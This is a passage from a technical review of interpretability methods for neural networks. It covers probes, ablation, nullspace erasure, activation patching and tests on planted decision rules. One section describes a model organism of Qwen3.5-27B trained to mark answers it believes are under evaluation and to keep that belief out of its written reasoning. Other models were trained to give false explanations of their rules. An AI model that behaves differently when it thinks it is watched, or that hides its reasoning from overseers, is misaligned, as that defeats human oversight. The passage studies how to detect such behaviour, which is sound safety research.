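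The method performed worse than these averages in narrow layers. At a width of 8, it reported a class effect that wasn't there in 14% of runs. The researchers also planted a direction shared by the word and class effects. The method detected this overlap in 89% of runs at a width of 2,048, but in only 36% at a width of 32 and 9% at a width of 8. A finding of "no overlap" in a very narrow layer would therefore be almost uninformative. The language models in the study had widths of 768 to 2,048, where the method detected the overlap in more than 80% of runs.

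Hand-built activations test an estimator when its assumptions hold. In real text, two uses of "walk" may come from the same document, so the errors in the two halves could be correlated, and the method would count that correlation as interaction.

### Networks trained on a known task

Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages, in 37,800 runs. They chose how strongly each word, each class and each combination of the two affected the next token. In some languages, the combination had no effect of its own, but networks with ReLU units still showed an interaction in 45% of runs on those languages. The interaction was small, with a median share of 0.0056 in the widest networks.

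The researchers had first tested the method on hand-built activations, where it seldom reported an interaction that was absent. This result is therefore more likely to reflect interactions created by the networks than a very high false-positive rate. A single ReLU unit can create an interaction. Suppose the word effect and the class effect are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the unit computes $\max(0, \text{word} + \text{class})$. It outputs 2 when both effects are $+1$ and 0 in the other three cases. The best additive fit predicts 1.5 when both effects are $+1$, 0.5 when they differ, and −0.5 when both are $-1$, which leaves an interaction of 0.5 or −0.5 in each case.

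Knowing what a network learned from is therefore different from knowing what its activations contain. In six pretrained language models, the interaction made up 10% to 24% of the word and class structure for nouns and verbs. This share is far larger than in the small networks, but some of it may likewise come from the architecture rather than from anything special about "walk" as a verb.

Researchers who want to know a network's algorithm as well as its task have to build the algorithm into the network. The compiler Tracr translates a short program into transformer weights, so its users know where each variable is represented. Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so the InterpBench collection offers transformers trained to follow a specified circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models, whose full algorithm nobody knows. It scores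 a method by intervening on the components or directions the method selects and checking whether the model behaves as expected. In its original results, a supervised search for directions did best at locating variables, while sparse-autoencoder directions did no better than neurons.

### Reading a digit that is certainly there

Merin's protocol for computed values starts with a simpler case, a digit that the model carries forward from the question. Merin took a word problem and made ten versions that differ only in the last digit of one number. Any difference between the ten activations at the last prompt token must come from that digit. We can write the activation for question $q$ and digit $d$ roughly as

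$$h_{q,d} = c_q + v_d$$

where $c_q$ stands for everything else about the question. Subtracting the average of the ten versions removes $c_q$ and leaves $v_d - \bar{v}$. An ordinary probe has to pick out $v_d$ while $c_q$ changes from question to question. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions was only 5% to 7% of the spread between questions.

The table gives accuracy on questions that were absent from the training data, where guessing would score 0.10.

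| | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Single prompts, 5,249 training questions | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Single prompts, 45,249 training questions | not run | 0.31 | not run | 0.52 |

The single-prompt scores are biased upward, because Merin picked the best layer using the test questions. But the minimal-pair probe has more information, because it sees all ten versions of each test question. It can therefore show that the digit is present but can't read it from one new prompt. More data might also help the ordinary probe a little. The last doubling of the training set added less than 0.01 to its score on questions from the main test set and up to 0.018 on questions from the source of the extra data.

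Probe accuracy also depends on how much the prompts vary. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", the ordinary probe read both numbers at the last token with 96% to 100% accuracy. A study that used only bare sums could be very misleading about how well the same probe works on word problems.

Merin considered whether the digit might be hard to read because its directions carry an unusual amount of other information. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing the digit with a random word changed the activation along directions that carry about as much other information, yet the ordinary probe identified the word with 24% to 74% accuracy and the digit with only 12% to 14%. The word produced a larger change than the digit. In Ouro-2.6B, the word's change was larger and also lay along directions that carry less other information.

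### Testing the operation swap

Once a probe beats the copy ceiling, Merin switches the operation from $a+b$ to $a-b$, a step called the operation swap. Let $S_+$ and $S_-$ be the scores on the two kinds of problem. The swap computes

$$D_+ = S_+(a+b) - S_+(a-b), \qquad D_- = S_-(a-b) - S_-(a+b), \qquad I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

If the network always makes sums easier to read by a small amount $p$, this adds $p$ to $D_+$ and subtracts $p$ from $D_-$. The two $p$ terms cancel in $I$, which is positive only if the readable combination changes with the operation.

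In the first version, $S$ was a probe's accuracy above the copy ceiling. Merin tried this version on a positive control, a case where the value must be present. Qwen2.5-7B solved short problems by writing an intermediate digit $b$ and then the answer, and Merin tested the activation one token before the model wrote $b$. The swap gave $I = 0.017$, too low to count as a detection, although the model was about to write the digit correctly. As noted earlier, even arbitrary functions of the operands were readable at this position, so accuracy could hardly distinguish the sum from the difference.

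The second version replaces accuracy with shares of the remaining variance, as in the Ouro comparison of $a+b$ and $a-b$. To set its threshold, Merin built 420 "null worlds", which are sets of artificial activations that contain copies of the inputs and a generic nonlinear mixture but no separate term for the value in question. Among these, the largest ratio of $I$ to the needed combination's average share was 0.19. Merin multiplied this by 1.5 and rounded up to get the threshold of 0.30.

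Merin then fixed the procedure and applied it to new controls. The procedure detected the answer in Qwen2.5-7B (0.65) and the intermediate digit in Mistral-7B (0.48), both one token before the model wrote the value. It detected nothing in 420 new null worlds. Merin had substituted Mistral-7B for Qwen2.5-1.5B after seeing that the latter solved only 78% of the problems, short of the 80% the rules required. The statistic was already fixed before this substitution.

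The accuracy version gave $I = 0.157$ in Ouro, but the null worlds show that generic mixing alone could produce 0.14. Merin therefore relies on the variance version for Ouro.

A further test found a limit to the new version. Merin trained five small transformers on sequences that give $x$ and $z$, then six filler tokens, then $w$. The answer is

$$T[x \circ z] + w \pmod{23}$$

where $\circ$ is an arithmetic operation and $T$ is a fixed table that scrambles its result. The network needs $s = x \circ z$ but never writes it. An intervention method called distributed alignment search found that all five networks used $s$ at the semicolon, eight tokens before the answer. The operation swap detected $s$ there, but also at every other position, including those where the network made no use of it. It also gave a false positive in one of 270 new null worlds. A positive swap is therefore evidence that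 the value is present but does not show where the network uses it.

### Testing the clamp

The protocol's last step, which Merin calls the clamp, replaces only the part of an activation that encodes the candidate value. Replacing a random part of the same size gives the baseline. Merin counts a value as used only if the effect is at least 10 percentage points above this baseline.

In the positive control with Qwen2.5-7B, clamping $b$ just before the model wrote it produced the other problem's digit in 61% of pairs. Clamping it at the written digit changed the answer four tokens later in 81% of pairs. Merin acknowledges that both results were almost guaranteed. The small transformers were a harder test because they never write $s$. The clamp's effect exceeded the random baseline by 60 to 98 percentage points in all five. The clamp showed no use of $s$ in control networks whose task didn't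 require it.

Merin removes the directions that carry copies of the inputs before clamping, and this can reverse the conclusion. At the end of the equation for $b$, clamping changed the digit that Qwen2.5-7B wrote in 30% of pairs when the copies were left in place, but in only 2% when they were removed. Replacing only the copied digit changed the written digit in 96% of pairs. Without removing the copies, a researcher would have concluded that the model had already computed $b$ and was using it, when most of the effect came from an input.

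Removing copies can also remove much of the value itself. In the small transformers, one form of the clamp reliably detected a used value only when at least 55% of the value's directions remained after the removal. One of Merin's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B kept only 35% to 54%, so its mostly negative results are weak evidence that the model doesn't use the values tested.

### What the minimal-pair protocol left unresolved

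Merin applied the protocol to a claim by Kudo and colleagues (2026) that language models work out intermediate answers only while writing their reasoning step by step. An ordinary probe seemed to contradict this. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, the probe decoded the intermediate digit at the last prompt token with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common digit. But the operation swap was inconclusive at every position, and the clamp had little effect after Merin removed the copies.

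In a cruder but more informative test, Merin replaced the whole activation, at every layer and at all five positions between the equation for $b$ and the token before the answer, with the activation from a problem that had the same answer but a different intermediate digit. For example, the two problems could be $1 + 5$ and $3 + 3$, with intermediate digits 5 and 3. If the model carries its intermediate digit through those positions on its own, putting the second problem's digit into the first should give $1 + 3 = 4$, which neither problem would normally produce. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the operand's own token produced it in 88% to 90%, so the test could detect information that the model used.

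This design cannot detect an answer that the model has already finished computing, because both problems have the same answer. When Merin used problems with different answers, the replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, which is above zero but below the 10% required for a positive result. Most of the effect came from the equals sign just before the answer, although Merin found this in an analysis planned after seeing the data. The model may begin to form the answer there, or it may hold copies of the inputs.

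The Ouro result also remains open. In the small transformers, Merin weakened the data used to find the value's directions until the signal was as faint as in Ouro. A similar clamp still moved the answer in 44% to 98% of pairs, which makes the 4% in Ouro look small. But networks trained from scratch on one task may store a value more neatly than a language model does, so the comparison can't rule out some use of the value in Ouro. All this evidence comes from one independent researcher's preprint and a few kinds of simple problem.

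### Language models with planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted decision rules in 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Each copy reads ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answers yes or no by following a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of them. For example, the answer might be yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The researchers kept only models whose answers matched their tree's on more than 95% of validation examples.

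Some of the models also learned to describe the true rule, some learned to give a confident explanation based on unrelated fields, and the rest learned no explanation. This lets the researchers check whether an interpretability method reveals anything a user couldn't learn by asking the model.

In each test, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of one method, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to the other 90 inputs. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, with 90% intervals of about two points either way.

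| Information in addition to the ten samples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
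| None, with a vote among decision trees instead of GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Only gradients and relevance patching clearly improved on the samples. Gradients measure how much a small change to each field's input would shift the decision, and relevance patching is a related attribution method. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing never beat the samples by more than half a point. When the model described its rule truthfully, asking it worked better than any method based on its internals.

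Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much internal access can help. Let $D$ be the samples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of an interpretability method, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the decision. If $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(Y; W \mid D,V,X)}$$

A method that adds no information about the decision cannot improve an ideal predictor, but it could still improve GPT-5.1, which is not ideal. The last row of the table comes from a simple program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten samples and takes a majority vote. The program is given the kind of rule to look for but uses no information from inside the model, and it beats the samples-only baseline by two to three and a half points. Relevance patching is 2.6 points ahead of this program when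 there is no explanation, but only 0.2 points ahead when the explanation is false. Part of its advantage over the usual baseline may therefore come from compensating for GPT-5.1's weak use of the samples.

How much a method appears to help also depends on how it is scored. The researchers compared the fields named in each extracted rule with those in the true rule, using F1, which penalises both missed and extra fields. Without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4% and the baseline 61.6%. This gap of 16.8 points compares with a gap of 4.7 points in prediction accuracy. Predicting a decision requires the thresholds as well as the fields. With four fields in the tree, relevance patching was still much better at naming them (an F1 of 56.7% against 34.0%), but its predictions were only 3.6 points more accurate.

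To find out why the other methods added so little, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores each method gave to fields in the car-purchase models. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained an extra 56% of the variance in the relevance-patching scores, 19% in the gradient scores, and 2% or less in the scores from the other methods. Almost half the variance in the logit-lens scores depended on which field was being scored, and such a score can accurately reflect the activations without revealing anything about the decision.

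To test whether a better prompt would get more out of the weaker methods, the researchers had an AI agent spend about 25 hours on 78 attempts to improve the procedure. The agent discarded variants that used sparse-autoencoder features, attention weights and hidden states. The best procedure it found still relied on relevance patching and raised accuracy by only one or two points.

### A planted sign of evaluation awareness

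A decision tree has an exact answer, but many safety questions concern properties that are harder to define. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an attempt to train one such property into a model. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained the model to omit this belief from its written reasoning while keeping the symbol in its answer. The symbol serves as a label for whether the model recognised each prompt as a test.

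They used it to compare the ten linear probes with two other kinds of method. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation favours by approximating the effect of the remaining layers. The researchers scored it in 22 ways based on words about evaluation and deployment. An Activation Oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. All the methods came from the original Qwen model, so none could learn what the symbol meant.

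The table gives AUROCs for predicting the symbol just before the model begins its reasoning. It includes the best readout of each kind and the difference-in-means direction built from 16 pairs of prompts. WildChat contains real user conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two sets contain prompts with cues that may suggest a test.

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
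|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| 16-pair probe direction | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Best Jacobian Lens readout | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best Activation Oracle readout | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

No method worked on all four sets, and none did clearly better than chance on Triggers. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best of many readouts on the same data. The oracle's 0.632, for example, is the best of 18 readouts. The base model without the oracle's fine-tuning reached 0.580 when its readout was chosen the same way.

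The BBH scores are especially doubtful. Every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A method can therefore score well by detecting the prompt format. Without BBH, the median for the same readouts falls to 0.527 for the best probe, 0.657 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

The symbol may not measure evaluation awareness as most people understand it. The researchers had another language model read the original model's reasoning and note whether it mentioned a test-like question or a user who seemed to be testing it. The fine-tuned model added the symbol to 72.4% of the prompts that had led the original to mention a test-like question, and to 16.5% of the rest. The relation was slightly reversed for suspicion about the user's intent, with the symbol added to 10.6% of the prompts that had raised it and 23.7%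 of the rest. The fine-tuned model also added the symbol to nearly every multiple-choice question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but to only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

The training data may explain some of this. The researchers kept benchmark prompts that had produced the symbol and real conversations that hadn't, so the model could have learned to associate the symbol with the format of benchmark prompts. But format cannot explain everything, because what the model was told about evaluation also changed the symbol's rate. Telling it that nobody was evaluating it reduced the rate to below 1% on every set. Telling it that an evaluation was under way raised the rate on HarmBench from 5% to 94.3%, but the rate stayed below 7% on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

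The low scores could therefore mean that the methods fail to detect awareness, or that they measure something other than what the symbol tracks. The 16-pair direction shows how hard it is to tell which. It was almost useless for predicting the symbol outside BBH, but pushing the model's activations along it raised the rate on Triggers from 4.8% to 45.7%, and pushing them the other way reduced the rate to zero.

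### Positive controls for a failed detection

A good method can still score at chance if the activations contain no signal or the testing procedure cannot detect one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), a single-author preprint, includes a check for each possibility.

The experiments tested whether eight open models could report changes to their own activations. In some runs, Ferrara altered the activations and asked the model whether anything had changed. In sham runs, the question was the same but nothing had changed. A model that always says yes would be right in every altered run, so the score compares the hit rate $H$ with the false-alarm rate $F$ from the sham runs:

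$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. If a model outputs yes equally often in both kinds of run, $d'$ is zero.

The models' answers had an AUROC of about 0.5007, no better than guessing. Ferrara checked the procedure by fine-tuning a model to report such changes. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, even though the changes were in directions absent from its training. Ferrara also fitted linear probes to the activations of two models to check for a signal. The probes detected altered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and none of the 200 probes fitted to shuffled labels did as well. Since the information was present and the procedure could register a correct report, the failure was in the models' reports.

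A fine-tuned model's near-perfect performance shows that the procedure can detect a strong signal, but not that it would detect a faint one. Ferrara addressed this with an equivalence test, which limits any remaining effect on yes-or-no answers to less than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, those answers never varied, but the model's stated confidence separated altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

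A similar check would make the evaluation-awareness results easier to interpret. A probe trained directly on the symbol could show how much a linear readout can recover about it from the activations. If that probe did well on Triggers, the other methods' failure there would be more informative.

### From planted properties to natural ones

Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that perform poorly on simple planted rules are unlikely to work in a real audit. This is reasonable if the planted rules are easier than a real audit in every relevant way, which is hard to guarantee. The sparse autoencoders in their study came from GemmaScope, a collection that predates the fine-tuning. They may lack directions for whatever the fine-tuning added, so the poor result could be partly due to a mismatch that wouldn't arise with a property learned in ordinary training.

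Success on a planted property is also weak evidence if the planted signal is stronger than the natural one. In Merin's positive controls for the operation swap, the needed combination explained 11% to 15% of the remaining variance, compared with less than 1% in Ouro. A positive control is most convincing when its signal is about as strong as the one being studied and lies about as far from the output.

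A natural property can sometimes serve as its own control. Qwen2.5-7B learned to represent the unnamed country in the capital-city prompts described earlier without special training. Merin first replaced whole activations at the city's token, without fitting any directions, and this changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. Merin then tested the clamp, which worked almost as often. This is direct evidence that the clamp can work on something a language model learned by itself. The evidence is limited to one strong signal, since removing the copies left 99% of the country's directions intact.

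### Whether rankings of methods hold across testbeds

Within Pando, the ranking was fairly stable. Relevance patching beat the samples-only baseline whether GPT-5.1 saw 3 samples or 50, although its lead was largest with few samples (about 10 points with three, when there was no true explanation). Pando also found no important differences between decisions about cars, films and safety policies. But all these tests used the same base model, kind of rule and language models to interpret the output, so they could share biases.

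The ranking in the evaluation-awareness study changed between prompt sets. On BBH, the 16-pair direction came first, followed by the best probe, the Jacobian Lens and the Activation Oracle. On EvalAwareBench, the order was reversed. The first-word shortcut makes the BBH ranking unreliable, but the oracle also moved from third on WildChat to first on EvalAwareBench. Ranking by median AUROC hides these changes.

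The two studies don't show which methods are better in general, because they had almost no methods in common and measured different things. The logit lens added nothing in Pando, whereas the Jacobian Lens, which also translates activations into words, had the highest median in the evaluation-awareness study. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a method scores well in Pando by identifying which inputs determine a decision, while in the evaluation-awareness study it can predict the symbol by detecting that a prompt looks like a test.

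## Can interventions confirm what a probe found?

Researchers need an intervention to show that a network uses the information a probe can read. In many interventions, the probe determines what to change, so a mistake in the probe can carry over into the test meant to check it.

### Ablation, erasure and patching

The simplest intervention, ablation, deletes one direction. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ with

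$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

and lets the later layers continue from $h'$. Researchers commonly read a large fall in accuracy as evidence that the network needs the property, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't.

Deleting one direction may leave the property readable from others, so iterative nullspace projection repeats the deletion. The researcher fits a linear probe, deletes its direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and continues until new probes do no better than chance. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers use this kind of erasure to remove what linear probes can read about a property, then check whether the network's output changes.

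Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores an activation from this run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the model's own. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the replaced component matters for recalling the location. To patch only one direction $v$ of length one, the researcher copies just the part of activation $h_A$ that lies along it into $h_B$:

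$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

### How a probe's errors carry over

In the sentence "The boy with the keys opens the door", the verb has to agree with "boy" and ignore "keys". Suppose an activation is $h = (s, n)$, where $s$ is $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, and $n$ records the number of the nearby noun in the same way. If the two nouns have the same number in every training sentence, an L2 penalty makes the probe weight them equally, so its direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Ablating that direction has these effects:

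$$(1, 1) \to (0, 0) \qquad\qquad (-1, 1) \to (-1, 1)$$

When both nouns are plural, the ablation deletes the number information for both, so a researcher can't tell whether a fall in accuracy came from losing the subject's number. When the nouns differ in number, as in the example sentence, the ablation deletes nothing, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need the subject's number.

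Flexible probes can also mislead by recovering information that is irrelevant to the network's task. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer on two arithmetic tasks, each of which required the remainders of two of the three inputs. Nonlinear probes also recovered the remainder of the irrelevant input, whereas linear probes generally did not. Lepori and colleagues also tried counterfactual embeddings, which are activations altered until a probe outputs a different value. The network's answers did not change to match, even for variables that other causal methods showed it was using. The researchers concluded that the altered activations had only fooled the probe. Altering activations this way can work, as it did for Li and colleagues with Othello-GPT.

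Amnesic probing was not very informative about these networks either. On a simpler task, it weakly supported the same account of the algorithm as the other methods did. On the two-task network, it missed a division of labour that Lepori and colleagues found with their own method, which searches for the weights that compute a variable. When they disabled the weights for a variable that only one task needed, the network failed at that task but kept some of its performance on the other.

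### Fitting a new probe after the ablation

*Refit the Probe*, a preprint by Yuhang Jiang, describes a check that requires only one more probe. After the ablation, the researcher trains a new probe on the altered activations. If it is as accurate as the old one, the ablation did not remove the property.

Jiang trained 60 four-layer networks of five kinds, including transformers and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. The networks tracked parity, the depth of nested brackets, or the running product of a sequence of permutations. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 networks. On the bracket task, networks lost nearly a third of their accuracy after the removal, although new probes recovered the depth as well as before.

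Ablating the direction a probe reads can leave the property in the activation. Suppose the activation is $h = (y, y)$, which stores the property $y$ twice, and the probe reads only the first entry. Ablating the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ from the second entry. The network fails if its later layers read the first entry and is unaffected if they read the second. The property is still present in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

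Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to remove many directions, and removed equally many random directions for comparison. The loss is relative to chance:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after removal}}{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

On the parity and permutation tasks, removing one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set of directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. An appendix lists drops of 19% and 32% from removing one direction in two kinds of parity network, which are hard to reconcile with the 4.9% maximum.

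The table gives averages over four training runs for some of the networks. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M are pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, small Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
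| Parity, small LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.42 |

The losses of 0.71 and 0.89 in the pretrained models are far above the random baselines, but they varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. Many of the erasures were incomplete. Among the small networks, new probes fell to chance in every run for only 3 of the 15 combinations. In the pretrained models, they fell to chance in 4 of 16 runs. In the small LSTM, a new probe still read parity with 86% accuracy after 100 removals, so by the preprint's own standard, the network's collapse doesn't show that it needed parity.

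The parity result is also less surprising because the erasures took place close to the output. In most of the small networks, the probe could first read parity reliably at the last layer. In the pretrained models, it could first do so within the last three layers of Pythia and the last two of Mamba. Parity is the answer these networks have to give, so we would expect a network to fail if no linear probe can find it just before a mostly linear output step. One small Mamba network is a puzzling exception, since it kept its full accuracy after an erasure that left a new probe at 0.514. It may have stored parity in a nonlinear form, which this method does not remove.

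### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Jiang also compared layers, but only by removing one direction at a time. On the bracket task, the probe scored highest at a different layer from the one where ablation did the most damage.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12th of 12 | 19% | 8th | 30% |
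| Pythia-410M | 23rd of 24 | 4% | 10th | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 24th of 24 | 1% | 20th | 46% |

This supports a narrower claim than the preprint's abstract, which describes a gap between readability and the damage from deleting the variable. One-direction ablation doesn't delete the variable, so it can only show that some layers are more sensitive than others to the loss of one direction. On parity, Pythia-160M had its best probe and its largest loss at the same layer. The best layer can also be only slightly better than others. On the bracket task, Pythia-160M's probe was close to its maximum from the seventh layer on, so the eighth layer was nearly as readable as the twelfth.

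Two technical errors can produce false results in this kind of comparison. The first is fitting the probe to one set of numbers and intervening on another. This can happen with Mamba because its software returns a layer's output and the running total separately, and the stored total is one layer out of date. An earlier analysis that overlooked this suggested that the pretrained Mamba had no fragile layer. The second error comes from dividing each entry of the activation by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, as researchers often do. Converting the probe's direction back to the original scale requires dividing by the standard deviation again, so an entry with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets 100 times the weight of an entry with a standard deviation of 1. The activations may hardly vary along the resulting direction, in which case ablating it has little effect regardless of what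 the network uses.

### Checking an intervention with a separate probe

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, which they revised in 2025, used separately trained "validation probes" to measure what an intervention had changed. Completeness is how fully the intervention changed the target property, and selectivity is how well it preserved other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different quantity.)

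If an intervention is meant to change singular to plural, completeness is the probability that the validation probe assigns to plural afterwards. If it is meant to remove a property with $k$ possible values, the goal is a uniform distribution $U$:

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(P_{\text{after}}, U)$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With two values, a probe that still gives one of them 90% yields $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Selectivity uses the validation probe for another property and compares its predictions before and after:

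$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

where $m$ is the largest distance possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of average completeness $C$ and average selectivity $S$, or $2CS/(C+S)$. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences like the one about the boy and the keys. They targeted the subject's grammatical number and aimed to preserve the nearby noun's number. The table shows results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

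| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value using a nonlinear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Same aim, with an ensemble of attacks | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Same aim, in repeated steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
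| Iterative nullspace projection | Removes linear information | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes linear information with as few directions as possible | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. The three gradient methods scored highest in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. More reliable interventions generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. With most settings, AlterRep reversed nearly all of BERT's choices, which were 98.6% correct before the intervention.

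These validation probes avoid some of the circularity. Canby and colleagues trained them on different sentences than those used to train the probes that guided the interventions, and chose the sentences so that whether one noun was singular or plural was independent of the other. A chance pattern in one training sample is therefore unlikely to affect both sets of probes, and the validation probes should not confuse the two nouns in the way the earlier example described.

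A validation probe can still misjudge an intervention, because it is only one way of reading the activation. If $h = (y, y)$ and the intervention ablates the first entry, a validation probe that reads that entry gives a completeness of 1, while a confident one that reads the second gives a score near 0. In fact, $y$ is still fully recoverable from the second entry. The score can also mislead when an intervention changes a value instead of removing it. If $y = 1$ and the intervention moves the first entry to $-2$, the activation becomes $(-2, 1)$. A validation probe that adds the entries gets $-1$ and reads the opposite value, so completeness is high even though the second entry still holds the original value.

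Another problem, which Canby and colleagues acknowledge, is that the completeness score for removal may be low even when the removal has worked. No English sentence has a subject with its number erased, so the validation probes were not trained on activations like the ones these methods produce. Nothing in their training makes them assign 50% each to singular and plural when number has been removed.

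Training a new probe on the altered activations avoids this problem, but that probe may recover information the model cannot use, because, as Canby and colleagues point out, a pretrained model's later layers cannot relearn how to read an altered activation. A refitted probe is the better test of whether an erasure worked, while a fixed validation probe better reflects what the model can still use, provided it reads the activation in roughly the way the later layers do.

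### The dispute over subspace patching

Patching along a direction can change the output in exactly the expected way even if the network does not normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden entries:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the network receives $x = 1$ and the researcher patches in the activation for $x = 5$ along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two entries. The activation changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output we would expect if the patched direction normally carried the input, but the patch left the third entry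 unchanged. The output changed because the difference in the first entry between the two inputs made the second entry nonzero.

The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the order of the two names, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They found one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds.

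The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by the gap between the two names' scores. A 100% reduction removes the preference on average.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
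| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The layer's output weights map the disconnected part of the MLP direction to zero, so this part cannot affect anything downstream. Yet removing it eliminated most of the effect of patching the direction, and patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. By contrast, the effect of patching the residual-stream direction was similar when the researchers removed the part that the relevant attention heads cannot read, and when they patched the whole activation. They regard this direction as faithful to the model's computation and the MLP direction as an "interpretability illusion".

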